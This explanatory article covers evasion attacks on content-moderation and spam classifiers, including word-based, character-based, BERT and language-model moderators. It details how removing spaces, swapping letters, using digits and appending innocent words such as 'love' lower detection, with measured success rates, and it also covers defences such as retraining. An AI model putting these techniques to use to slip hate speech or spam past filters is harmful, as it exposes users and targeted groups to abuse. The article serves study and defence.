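# How small text changes fool content-moderation classifiers, and how much this matters on real platforms

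## How automated moderation reads and scores a post

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. Large platforms first check posts with classifiers, which are programs that assign a text to a class, such as hateful or not hateful, usually by giving it a score. Small changes to a text can mislead a classifier. Aalto University's *Hate speech-detecting AIs are fools for 'love'* describes 2018 experiments in which "I hate you" was classified as hateful but "Ihateyou love" was not. A human reader mentally restores the missing spaces and ignores the stray word. Computer scientists call such a change an evasion attack, meaning that it makes a trained classifier misjudge the input without changing the classifier.

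### From post to decision

"I hate you" serves here as an example of a short post that breaks a platform's rules, though whether it does depends on the policy and on whom the words address. When someone posts it, software first splits the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. A model converts the tokens into numbers and computes a score, often between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a violation is more likely. The platform acts if the score is above a set threshold.

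One program can assess a post and another can decide what to do with it. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and an enforcement system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it for human review. The social network Bluesky also has milder labels, which hide a post or add a general warning. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) uses timing to infer which labels come from software. Labels that arrive within seconds and in large numbers are probably automatic, while a delay of hours or days suggests that a person applied them.

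With a single threshold, software either removes a post or allows it. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses a policy with two thresholds, under which software decides posts with high or low scores and people judge those in between. Suppose a platform sets the thresholds at 0.3 and 0.9. "I hate you" is removed if it scores 0.95 and goes to a reviewer if it scores 0.6. "Ihateyou love", at 0.1, goes online without anyone at the platform seeing it. A reviewer would have understood it at once, but its score is too low for it to be sent to one. Only a user's report or some signal beyond the text, such as the account's past behaviour, would bring it to the platform's attention.

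Raising the threshold for removing a post means missing more harmful posts but taking down fewer innocent ones. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before they took content down. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta's New Content Moderation* quotes him as saying that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but would also remove fewer innocent people's posts. A higher threshold also makes evasion easier, because an attacker needs a smaller drop in the score to get a post through. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a production system that screens items for low quality rather than hate, and its threshold is chosen to keep the share of missed items within a target. The system also includes audits of a sample of the items that passed automatically, and audits like these can catch altered posts that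 nobody reported.

Scores matter even where no post is removed automatically, because they can set the order of human review. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in 2022 and then scored them with publicly available classifiers. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Reviewers who start with the highest scores would therefore find much of the hate quickly, but they would not reach a post that a text change had moved far down the ranking.

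At Meta, the reviewer may now also be a model. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that large language models have replaced half of all human review requests. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still make the most complex and high-impact decisions, such as final appeals over disabled accounts. Employees told The Guardian that older classifiers remain in use alongside the new models, according to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Several kinds of model may therefore process an altered post, and they do not all split its text in the same way.

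### The same sentence in four kinds of model

A word-based model has a fixed vocabulary, drawn from its training data. In its simplest form, logistic regression, each word has a weight. The model adds the weights of the words in a post to a constant and squeezes the sum into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

Suppose a model has these invented weights: a constant of −1, then 0 for "I", +2 for "hate", +0.3 for "you" and −1.5 for "love". "I hate you" sums to 1.3, which gives a score of 0.79. If the user misspells "hate" as "haet", which is not in the vocabulary, the model substitutes the unknown token, a single placeholder for every word it lacks. With a weight of −0.2 for that placeholder, "I haet you" scores 0.29. "Ihateyou", without spaces, becomes one unknown token and scores 0.23, and "Ihateyou love" scores 0.06. Word-based neural networks use a list of numbers for each word instead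 of a single weight and take word order into account, but they also cannot recognize a word outside their vocabulary.

A classifier learns during training how to weigh the placeholder for unknown words, sometimes with odd results. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) found one neural network that seemed unusually good at not mistaking offensive tweets for hateful ones. Its vocabulary was so small that, on average, more than 40% of the words in each offensive test tweet fell outside it, and the network had learned to associate the placeholder with the non-hateful class.

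Character-based models use short runs of characters, called character n-grams, as their features. With a dot for each space, "i hate you" contains eight runs of three characters: i·h, ·ha, hat, ate, te·, e·y, ·yo and you. Removing the spaces gives "ihateyou", which contains six runs, three of them (hat, ate, you) shared with the original. The runs that included a space are gone, and they were the evidence of where words begin and end. Swapping two letters instead, as in "i haet you", keeps i·h, ·ha, ·yo and you but loses the other four, including hat and ate. The character models that Gröndahl and colleagues tested used runs of one to five characters, so they still have "hate" as a feature after the spaces are removed.

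Subword models fall between these two designs. The best known is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and researchers have since fine-tuned for many classification tasks. Its vocabulary of roughly 30,000 entries includes common words whole, and its tokeniser splits rarer words into fragments, so the unknown token seldom appears. "I hate you" becomes three tokens, but the misspelling "haet" becomes two or more fragments, perhaps "ha" and "et", which have little to do with hatred. For "ihateyou", the tokeniser takes the longest entry that matches from the left, then repeats the search on what remains. If the first fragment includes the h, "hate" never appears as a unit. Even if the tokeniser does split off "hate", the entry differs from the one for the separate word, because BERT's vocabulary lists fragments from inside a word separately from the same letters at the start of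 one.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of spelling changes in *HateCheck*, using a suite of 3,728 short test cases. Two BERT models recognised 89% and 91% of plain statements of strong dislike towards a named group. They recognised 70% and 59% of cases with two adjacent letters swapped, and 68% and 51% of cases with a missing space. They recognised the fewest cases, 44% and 38%, when spaces were added between the letters of a word. The altered cases also include other kinds of phrase, such as death wishes, so the spelling changes may not explain the whole drop.

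A language-model moderator is a large language model that a platform prompts or fine-tunes to judge whether content breaks a policy. It also works on subword tokens, and in many such models a word and the space before it form one token, so deleting spaces changes the tokens even if the letters stay the same. Its advantages are a far larger body of training text, which includes many misspellings and run-together words, and the ability to weigh the whole post against a written policy. It can often work out what an odd string of fragments means, but this is not guaranteed.

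Since a language model produces text, a platform that wants a threshold needs some way to turn the answer into a number. *PinSieve* does this with the values z that the model assigns to the tokens for "yes" and "no" at a fixed position in its answer:

score = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as −1, the score is 0.88. Other set-ups return only a label. When Tonneau and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, it gave one label per tweet, so there was no threshold to adjust.

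Converting a post to tokens can also discard information about how it looks. Readers notice bold type, colour and the position of words on the screen, but Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) argue in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* that moderation systems often ignore these cues because they operate on tokenised text.

### What attackers change and what they know

Gröndahl and colleagues sort alterations into three types. The first changes the inside of words, through typos or digits that resemble letters, as in "h4te". The second changes the boundaries between words by inserting or removing spaces. The third adds unrelated text to an otherwise unchanged message. "Ihateyou love" combines the last two by removing spaces and adding an unrelated word.

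Changes to words and boundaries work by destroying features, so their effect depends heavily on how a model splits up text. Added text can lower a score even when every hateful word is intact and in the model's vocabulary. In the invented word-based model above, for example, "I hate you love" scores 0.45, below a threshold of 0.5. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to classifiers weighing the whole text, which lets harmless parts offset hateful ones, even though a single hateful sentence makes a post hateful regardless of what surrounds it. Their suggested remedies include models that respond only to signs of hate. Old-fashioned keyword lists already do this, but they also flag people who quote abuse to condemn it.

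Attackers can alter text to fool a classifier without access to the model. Gröndahl and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the text completely but cannot see the model's parameters. For one of their six alterations, the attacker also knows, or guesses correctly, which words are common in the harmless part of the training data. Yang and colleagues study a black-box attack, in which the attacker sees only the classifier's safe or unsafe decision and sometimes a score. Their attacker has an ordinary account and few attempts, because repeated submissions may trigger rate limits, account restrictions or human review. On a real platform, even the classifier's output can be hard to see. A removal is obvious, but reduced reach is harder to detect. Tonneau and colleagues looked for signs that Twitter had reduced the reach of hateful tweets, but could not observe this directly because they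 had no data on views.

An attacker's message must stay readable to reach people, and studies vary in how well they check this. Gröndahl and colleagues concede that removing every space makes a sentence visibly harder to read. They argue that readers can still recover it and that an attacker would accept making them work a little, but they tested no readers. Röttger and colleagues had five trained annotators judge each of 3,901 draft cases, including altered spellings, and at least four of the five agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases. Yang and colleagues limited their main attacks to formats in which at least 80% of participants in a user study recognised the harmful message. If a study has no such check, some of its successful attacks may use texts that people could not read either.

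### Counting misses and false alarms

Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 posts, 100 of them hateful. An attacker then alters the hateful ones and submits them again.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts, unaltered | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| The same posts, altered | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Acceptable posts | 120 | 9,780 | 9,900 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful. Before the alteration it is 80 out of 200, or 40%. Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, here 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R into one number between 0 and 1, their harmonic mean:

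F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

That gives 0.53 before the alteration and 0.37 after. The classifier flags 120 of the 9,900 acceptable posts, a false-alarm rate of 1.2%.

The evasion rate is the share of altered violating posts that the classifier passes as acceptable. In this case it is 50%, or 50 of 100 posts. The classifier had already passed 20 of the 100 before they were altered, so if it still passes those 20, the alteration accounts for only 30 of the 50.

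Published evasion rates can be misread in the same way. Yang and colleagues tested thirteen moderation systems against DeepWordBug, an older program that makes small character edits to text. ShieldGemma 9B, a moderation model from Google, had an evasion rate of 38%, among the highest in the comparison. But the model had already missed 25% to 55% of the unaltered harmful texts, depending on the category, and more than 38% in three of the five categories. Its evasion rate therefore mostly reflects its performance on unaltered text rather than the effect of the edits.

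A classifier that flags every post has an evasion rate of zero, but it is useless because it also flags every harmless post. Any defence that lowers the threshold for flagging moves a classifier closer to this, and testing only on hateful texts cannot show how many harmless posts are wrongly flagged.

On a real platform, false alarms can outnumber correct flags because violations are rare. Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, 100,000 tweets would include 290 hateful ones. The classifier in the table, with its recall of 80% and false-alarm rate of 1.2%, would catch 232 of them and wrongly flag about 1,200 other tweets, a precision of 16%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, the kind that Yang and colleagues use to compare thresholds, its precision would be above 98%.

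The results on Twitter fit this arithmetic. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages, and GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. Many of the false alarms were crude or aggressive tweets that attacked no protected group. On average, such tweets made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets.

Companies rarely publish the figures needed to calculate a moderation system's miss rate or false-alarm rate. Heise online reports that in Meta's internal tests, language models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Because the article doesn't give the reviewers' own error rates, neither rate can be calculated from these figures.

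## Spam filters and appended innocent words

Spam filters are better documented publicly than the classifiers of social platforms. By the early 2000s, researchers could download working filters and archives of real spam to test them on. Spammers were already adding harmless words to their advertisements to get past filters that scored messages by their words. *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (Graham-Cumming, 2004) gives the example of a drug advertisement followed by a friendly note to "Johnny" about last night's dinner, written in white on a white background. The recipient sees only the advertisement, but a filter that processes the source text counts the words in both.

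### How harmless words cancel suspicious ones

Many filters of the time used a method called naive Bayes. In training, the program counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It then gives each new message a score, the log-odds:

log-odds = log(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + Σ log(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate))

The filter scores a message by adding up several terms. The first reflects the share of all mail that is spam. Each word in the message adds another term, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks the message if the total is above a threshold.

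Suppose that half of all mail is spam, so the first term is 0, and that the threshold is also 0. An advertisement contains three words that are each about 7.4 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Each adds 2 to the total, and a total of 6 means a 99.8% probability of spam. The spammer then appends ordinary words that each occur in 13.5% of legitimate messages and 10% of spam. Each adds log(10 / 13.5), or −0.3. Twenty of them bring the total to 0, and the 21st lowers it to −0.3, a 43% probability of spam, so the message passes even though it still contains all three suspicious words.

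Naive Bayes is called naive because it assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class of mail. But "meeting", "agenda" and "minutes" tend to occur together, so once a message contains the first, the other two add little evidence. Naive Bayes still counts each at full value, so many weak and largely redundant hints can outweigh a few strong ones. It also has no term for combinations of words, so it cannot use the fact that legitimate letters rarely mix office vocabulary with advertisements for pills.

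Dropping the independence assumption does not remove the weakness. Logistic regression, which spam researchers often call maximum entropy, fits all word weights jointly, so it can correct for words that usually occur together. But its score is still a sum, so an attacker can offset a positive term with negative ones.

### How many words it took

In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu tested the idea on a very short advertisement for a spyware remover. They appended between 10 and 400 random words, making 1,000 versions at each length, and ran them through two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. SpamBayes sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure. With 50 words from a list of common English words, it classed 984 of the 1,000 versions as unsure. With 100, it classed 943 as legitimate. Words drawn from a whole dictionary worked less well, and even with 200 of them,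 only 269 versions were classed as legitimate.

CRM114 caught every version. Adding common words tended to raise its spam score, which Wittel and Wu suggest may be because the words formed sequences that the filter associated with spam. The two filters had also learned from their examples in different ways, so the experiment can't show why their results differed. All the versions came from a single advertisement, which had very few words for the added ones to outweigh.

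A SpamBayes developer repeated the test later that year. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, reported that 781 of 1,000 versions passed as legitimate with 100 common words added, and 319 passed with 50. The unaltered advertisement scored 0.93 in this test, compared with 1.0 in the original, so it was closer to passing from the start.

In a larger 2005 study, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attribute partly to labelling errors. They then asked how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

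Without access to the filter, an attacker has to guess which words it treats as innocent. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because many spammers were already doing this and rare words had become a sign of spam. Adding common English words helped, but it usually took more than 1,000 of them. The best guesses were words much more common in ordinary English than in spam, which an attacker could find by comparing public collections of news articles or online discussions with a public spam archive.

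An attacker with an account behind the filter can do better by sending test messages. Lowd and Meek's procedure starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and changes the accepted message word by word until the filter only just blocks it. The attacker then adds one dictionary word at a time to this message, and any word that gets it accepted is a good word. A longer version of the procedure also ranks the good words by strength.

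| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes: words needed | Test messages | Logistic regression: words needed | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing public texts with spam | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Testing, first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Testing, strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail. But it gave some words very large negative weights, and an attacker who could find those words needed to append only nine to fool the filter. Training it to keep its weights smaller raised the number of words needed by 60% to 100%, but it was still easier to fool than naive Bayes.

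### What retraining achieved

Frequent retraining was the only defence Lowd and Meek found effective. Detecting lists of unrelated words would not be enough, since a spammer can copy a paragraph that contains the right ones. Adding random errors to the filter's verdicts would only force the attacker to send more test messages.

To test retraining, they added up to 100 good words to each spam message, stopping once it passed the filter. This reduced the amount of spam blocked by the original naive Bayes filter by 63% or 87%, depending on the word list, and the amount blocked by the logistic regression filter by more than 99%. They then retrained both filters on 5,000 further messages, in which the spam contained the added words, and duplicated these messages to give them extra weight. The retrained filters blocked about as much altered spam as the original filters had blocked unaltered spam.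 In the earlier example, a word that spammers overuse becomes common in spam, so retraining moves its value of −0.3 towards zero or makes it positive.

This is strong evidence that a filter can recover from an attack it has seen, but weaker evidence about the next attack, because the attacker in the experiment did not search for new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists of words.

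Retraining a filter on such spam can also make it misclassify legitimate mail, which contains the same ordinary words. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviews an experiment in which a filter that had learned from spam with added words became more likely to block legitimate messages. The experimenters proposed ignoring common words or giving them neutral weights, since attackers can guess these words most easily.

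### What spammers did over the years

Archives of spam show which tricks spammers used in practice. Graham-Cumming, then research director of an anti-spam group at the security company Sophos, analysed 28 million messages sent to the company's trap addresses between July 2003 and April 2004. About 80% contained some trick to confuse filters. Hidden innocent text remained popular, while splitting up suspicious words with HTML comments, which email programs do not display, was becoming less common. Messages without any trick were becoming more common, and he concluded that some spammers had noticed that tricks made their mail easier to spot. Others were combining more tricks. Spam at Hotmail contained an average of 1.33 tricks per message in 2003 and 1.73 a year later, according to notes on an Apache website from a 2004 talk by Geoff Hulten of Microsoft.

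In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Calton Pu and Steve Webb of Georgia Tech tracked such changes over several years. They ran SpamAssassin, a free filter with hundreds of hand-written rules, over a large public archive and recorded how often each rule matched. Irwin and Friedman summarised the results for 495 rules in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008). About 48% showed what Pu and Webb called extinction, where matches fell to zero or nearly zero. Another 13% showed co-existence, where spammers kept using a technique although the filter could detect it. The remaining 39% fluctuated or followed a mixed pattern.

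Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007 and classed 51% of rules as extinct and 31% as co-existing. These figures are hard to compare with Pu and Webb's because Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria and the replication used a different version of SpamAssassin. The extinct group in the replication could also include rules that had hardly ever matched anything. A rule can also go extinct while spammers keep using the trick it was written to catch. For example, one SpamAssassin rule matches four particular misspellings of "Viagra", so spammers can make it useless by switching to a fifth.

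Pu and Webb believed that filters had driven some tricks out of use. In 2010, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues examined this explanation in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* by running six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages. Most techniques became rarer after a release introduced a rule against them. Subject lines entirely in capitals, for example, fell from 13% of spam to 1%. But illegal characters in subject lines rose from 1% to 5% after SpamAssassin began to detect them, and declined only after 2008.

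Even for tricks that disappeared, the timing does not establish the cause. Pu and Webb attributed the decline of HTML obfuscation to filters, and Guerra and colleagues consider their own data consistent with that. But the decline began in late 2003, and SpamAssassin's rules against the trick first appeared in June 2004. Those rules cannot have started the decline, although other filters may have detected the trick earlier. Developers also tend to write rules against tricks that are common at the time, and a trick at its peak is likely to become rarer later whether or not the rule influences spammers.

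Some spammers also evidently kept using old techniques, perhaps because they had old mailing software. In 2010 the newest release was the best match for 60% of spam, while older releases were better for the rest. A filter that dropped its old rules could therefore let these spammers' messages through again.

Spammers have used hidden innocent text for an especially long time. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (Betts, Biddle and colleagues, 2024) compared the source text of spam from 2003 to 2018 with what a recipient would have seen. Of 984 messages examined by hand, 370 concealed something, and 214 of these contained whole hidden passages, such as extracts from books. Single hidden words inserted into suspicious sentences were much rarer, appearing in 23 cases and never after 2011. The researchers chose the sample to cover many kinds of message, so these numbers do not measure the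 technique's share of all spam. They also do not measure how often it worked, because the archive comes from trap addresses and does not record which messages would have passed a commercial filter.

Security companies still report the technique. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* (2025) describes it as widespread in malicious email. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) counts more than a million attacks since April in one campaign of fake shopping rewards. The attacks used hidden text meant to mislead both AI-based and older filters. Barracuda sells email protection, and its figure covers attacks it detected, so it shows how often spammers try the technique but not how often they succeed.

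### Evidence that added words cannot change

A filter can also check who sent a message and where its links lead. For *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* (2006), Ramachandran and Feamster studied more than 10 million spam messages that one spam trap collected over 18 months. They examined the network addresses that sent the messages, the hijacked computers behind many of those addresses, and whether the addresses were on public blacklists. In a Georgia Tech article about the work, Feamster argued that spammers can change their text more easily than developers can build filters, but find it harder to change how their mail travels through the network.

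The benefit depends on how a filter uses this information. If a bad sender reputation adds +4 to the log-odds in the earlier example, the total rises from +6 to +10. The attack still works, but the spammer needs 34 added words instead of 21. If the mail server refuses the sender before any program scores the text, adding words doesn't help.

Links are useful for a similar reason, because spammers who want customers must give them a working way to respond. In *Automatic identification and removal of low quality online information* (2008), Webb proposed using web addresses as evidence alongside the text. Webb also proposed giving spam features and legitimate features unequal weight. If each innocent word in the example counted for only −0.15, the spammer would need 41 of them, but innocent words would also do less to offset suspicious words in legitimate messages.

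Graham-Cumming listed sender blacklists, link-destination filtering and filters that keep learning among the most effective defences. This is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, and blacklists do let some spam through. Irwin and Friedman's collection includes 68,104 messages that had already passed blacklist and protocol checks and were sent to about 3,000 school users.

### How far hate speech is comparable

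Innocent words offset offensive ones in a hate-speech classifier's score just as they offset spam words in a spam filter's, as the Aalto experiments with "love" later confirmed. Spammers, however, can justify far more testing. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million advertisements delivered. Someone who wants to insult one person doesn't have the resources for that, although other users can copy a trick that one user discovers without repeating the tests.

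Spammers are also easier to catch because they send in bulk. A filter can recognise near-identical messages sent by the thousand, and a sending address soon acquires a reputation. A hateful post may be the only copy, contain no link and come from an account with no earlier violations. Reputation is therefore likely to help most against organised campaigns and repeat offenders, and least against first offences. However, spammers can hide a page of text in an email's formatting. Most social platforms give users little control over formatting, so readers can usually see any words a user adds.

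Hate speech is also much rarer than spam, which by 2004 made up the majority of email. A platform therefore cannot accept a false-alarm rate near the 10% of Lowd and Meek's filters. It needs a stricter threshold for flagging posts, which makes evasion easier.

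## The 2018 Aalto experiments: removed spaces and the word "love"

Researchers had known since the early 2000s that adding harmless words to spam could get it past a filter, but those working on hate-speech classifiers still assumed that users would not try to avoid detection. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues at Aalto University in Finland and the University of Padua in Italy rebuilt seven classifiers from recent papers, altered the hateful texts in the test data in six simple ways and measured how well the classifiers still recognised them as hateful.

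### The seven classifiers

Two of the classifiers are character-based, one using logistic regression and the other a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron. Both learned from 115,864 comments by Wikipedia editors, of which 13,590 were personal attacks.

The other five classifiers are word-based and were trained on tweets. One is a logistic regression model that sorts tweets into three classes: hateful, offensive but not hateful, and neither. Three are versions of CNN+GRU, a neural network that combines a component that detects short phrases with one that processes words in order. Each version was trained on a different one of the three datasets its designers had used. One dataset consists of the logistic regression model's tweets with the two non-hateful classes merged. Another has about 16,000 tweets labelled racist, sexist or neither, and the smallest has 2,435 tweets, 414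 of which express hatred of refugees or Muslims. The fifth classifier is an LSTM, another network that processes words in order, trained on the racism and sexism tweets.

On unaltered text, the choice of design made little difference. Gröndahl and colleagues retrained the four two-class designs on every dataset. On the Wikipedia comments, all four had F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.87, averaged over the two classes. But classifiers trained on one dataset scored 0.11 to 0.51 on the others. In a short summary of the paper, Gröndahl and colleagues call this poor performance across datasets the biggest issue in the field. It also makes their results harder to apply to platforms, whose classifiers are trained on different data.

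Most of the classifiers also mistook offensive language for hate speech. Of five two-class models tested on tweets that were offensive but not hateful, four labelled 60% to 77% of the tweets hateful, and the fifth did better only because its vocabulary lacked so many of the words. The models had apparently learned to react to particular words. According to Aalto University's *Technology that's better at detecting hate speech may also increase security risks*, an article about Gröndahl's later doctoral research, text classifiers are easy to fool because complex models, much like simpler ones, pick up simple features such as specific words.

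### Six ways to alter a text

The alterations had to be easy to automate and leave the message readable. To create typos, a program swaps two letters inside each word of four letters or more. It is more likely to pick letters near the middle, because research on reading had found that the first and last letters matter most for recognising a word. *Hate Speech Detection* (Pajola, 2018), a master's thesis on the same experiments, gives the example of "swords", which most often becomes "swrods". Another program replaces five letters of the alphabet with digits that resemble them, so that "hate" becomes "h4t3". Two more change only the spaces. One splits each content word at a random point, as in "I ha te you", and the other deletes every space.

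The remaining two alterations leave the message intact and add 10 to 50 unrelated words after it. These words come either from the 1,000 most common words in a large collection of books or from common words in the non-hateful training data. *Evading hate-speech detection*, a poster by Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues that Aalto University dates to June 2018, gives the example of "I hate you" followed by "good nice sweet" and similar words. Tweets in the datasets average about 20 words, so the added words often outnumbered the original ones. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that people could still tell where the message ended.

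The table gives the F1 score on the hateful class. Because the researchers altered only the hateful texts, the number of false alarms stayed the same, and any fall in the score comes from additional misses. As a rough guide, suppose a classifier with a score of 0.75 catches 75 of 100 hateful texts and raises 25 false alarms. If its score falls to 0.54, it catches about 46, and if it falls to 0.00, it catches none.

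| Classifier and data | Unaltered | Typos | Digits | Spaces inserted | Spaces removed | Common words added | Non-hateful words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-based logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Character-based perceptron, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| CNN+GRU, merged classes | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
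| CNN+GRU, racism and sexism | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| CNN+GRU, refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| LSTM, racism and sexism | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Word-based logistic regression, three classes | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Replacing letters with digits hurt every word-based model more than typos did, probably because it also changes short words such as "you", which the typo program leaves alone.

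The character-based models held up much better overall, and Gröndahl and colleagues recommend them for that reason. But both character-based models were trained on Wikipedia comments and all the word-based models on tweets, so the data could account for part of the difference. The choice of data clearly can matter, since with common words added, the same CNN+GRU design scored 0.64 on the racism and sexism tweets and 0.18 on the tweets about refugees and Muslims. Pajola also found that the two character-based models agreed on 98.85% of the Wikipedia test comments, so their results are hardly independent.

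### Why removing spaces works

For removed spaces, most of the difference comes from how the models process text. A word-based model treats "Ihateyou" as a single unknown token, and it does the same with a compliment or a 20-word tweet whose spaces have been removed. It therefore gives all such texts the same score and can only flag them all or pass them all.

The five word-based models let through practically all of the texts without spaces. Ordinary tweets outnumbered hateful ones in every training set, so the models probably learned to treat an unknown word as a sign of ordinary speech. A model that had learned to treat unknown words as a sign of hate would have flagged every text without spaces, including the harmless ones.

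When someone removes the spaces from a text, a character-based model loses only the character sequences that included a space. "I hate you" contains 40 sequences of one to five characters. "Ihateyou" keeps 17 of them and adds 13 new ones, such as "eyo".

Gröndahl and colleagues had expected removing spaces to do little harm, but the scores fell from 0.75 to 0.54 and 0.56. Inserting spaces had no effect on the same models. They attribute the difference to the importance of the beginnings and ends of words as evidence. "Ha te" still has the start and end of "hate", each next to a space, whereas "ihateyou" has neither. They did not test this explanation directly, but one of Pajola's examples fits it. The character-based logistic regression model gave the harmless sentence "You are a child" a 92% probability of being an attack, apparently because of the character sequence "you a", which includes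 a space.

When the researchers also removed all spaces from the training data, the models scored 0.74 and 0.72 on text without spaces. The letters alone therefore carry nearly enough information to recognise an attack. The original models did badly because they had given so much weight to runs of characters that include spaces, which anyone can delete.

### Added words and "love"

Adding words was the most effective alteration against the character-based models, lowering their scores to between 0.47 and 0.50. Under the assumptions above, a score of 0.47 means the classifier catches about 38 of 100 hateful texts. Words from the non-hateful part of the training data lowered the scores by only one or two points more than common English words did, so knowing the training data helped the attacker little. It helped much more against the LSTM, which scored 0.15 with words from the training data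 and 0.27 with common English words.

Gröndahl and colleagues write that CNN+GRU resisted all the attacks better than the LSTM when both were trained on the racism and sexism tweets. Their figures support this only for added words. CNN+GRU did worse than the LSTM with typos and digits, and about the same when the spaces changed.

Added words hardly affected the three-class model, which fell from 0.50 to 0.48 and 0.45. The model picks the class with the highest score, and for a hateful tweet the main alternative is usually "offensive", the class of 77% of its training tweets. Everyday words raise the score for "neither", which starts far behind, but do little to raise the score for "offensive". Gröndahl and colleagues therefore attribute the result to the classes in the data. CNN+GRU, trained on the same tweets with the two non-hateful classes merged, fell from 0.43 to 0.04 or less. The two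 models also differ in design, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. The third class did not protect the model against digits or removed spaces.

For their last attack, Gröndahl and colleagues deleted all spaces and added one word, "love". Deleting the spaces turns the text into a single unknown token. Its classification then depends on what the model has learned about unknown words, which an attacker cannot know in advance. "Love" adds a second token that is in the model's vocabulary and rarely occurs in hateful texts. One added word is also easier for readers to ignore than 50.

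With spaces removed and "love" added, the word-based models scored 0.00 or 0.01 and the character-based ones 0.52 and 0.55. These scores are almost the same as for removed spaces alone, so "love" added very little. It serves more as a safeguard against a model that treats unknown words as hateful. The researchers did not try adding "love" to a text with its spaces intact, so the experiments don't measure the effect of one friendly word by itself. The combined attack also lowered the scores that Google's Perspective, a commercial service, gave to nine example sentences.

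This attack cut the scores of the four word-based neural networks to zero or almost zero, but the paper's tables give different starting scores for them, even in the final version. The scores on unaltered tweets in the "love" table differ from those in the main table, by as much as 0.78 against 0.69. They may come from an earlier run, because the June poster gives 0.35 and 0.74 for two of the networks, close to the 0.36 and 0.74 in the "love" table. The paper also labels the "love" results as averages over both classes, which cannot be right, because a model that missed every hateful tweet but passed most ordinary ones would still average about 0.4. Pajola lists the same results as scores on the hateful class, next to the unaltered scores from the main table.

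### Which defences helped

The researchers tried adversarial training against all six alterations. They doubled the training set by adding an altered copy of every text, hateful or not, and then tested the retrained models on altered hateful texts. The table shows the results for one model of each kind.

| Alteration | Character-based logistic regression (0.75 on unaltered text): before | After retraining | LSTM (0.70 on unaltered text): before | After retraining |
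|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Digits | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Spaces inserted | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Common words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Non-hateful words added | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

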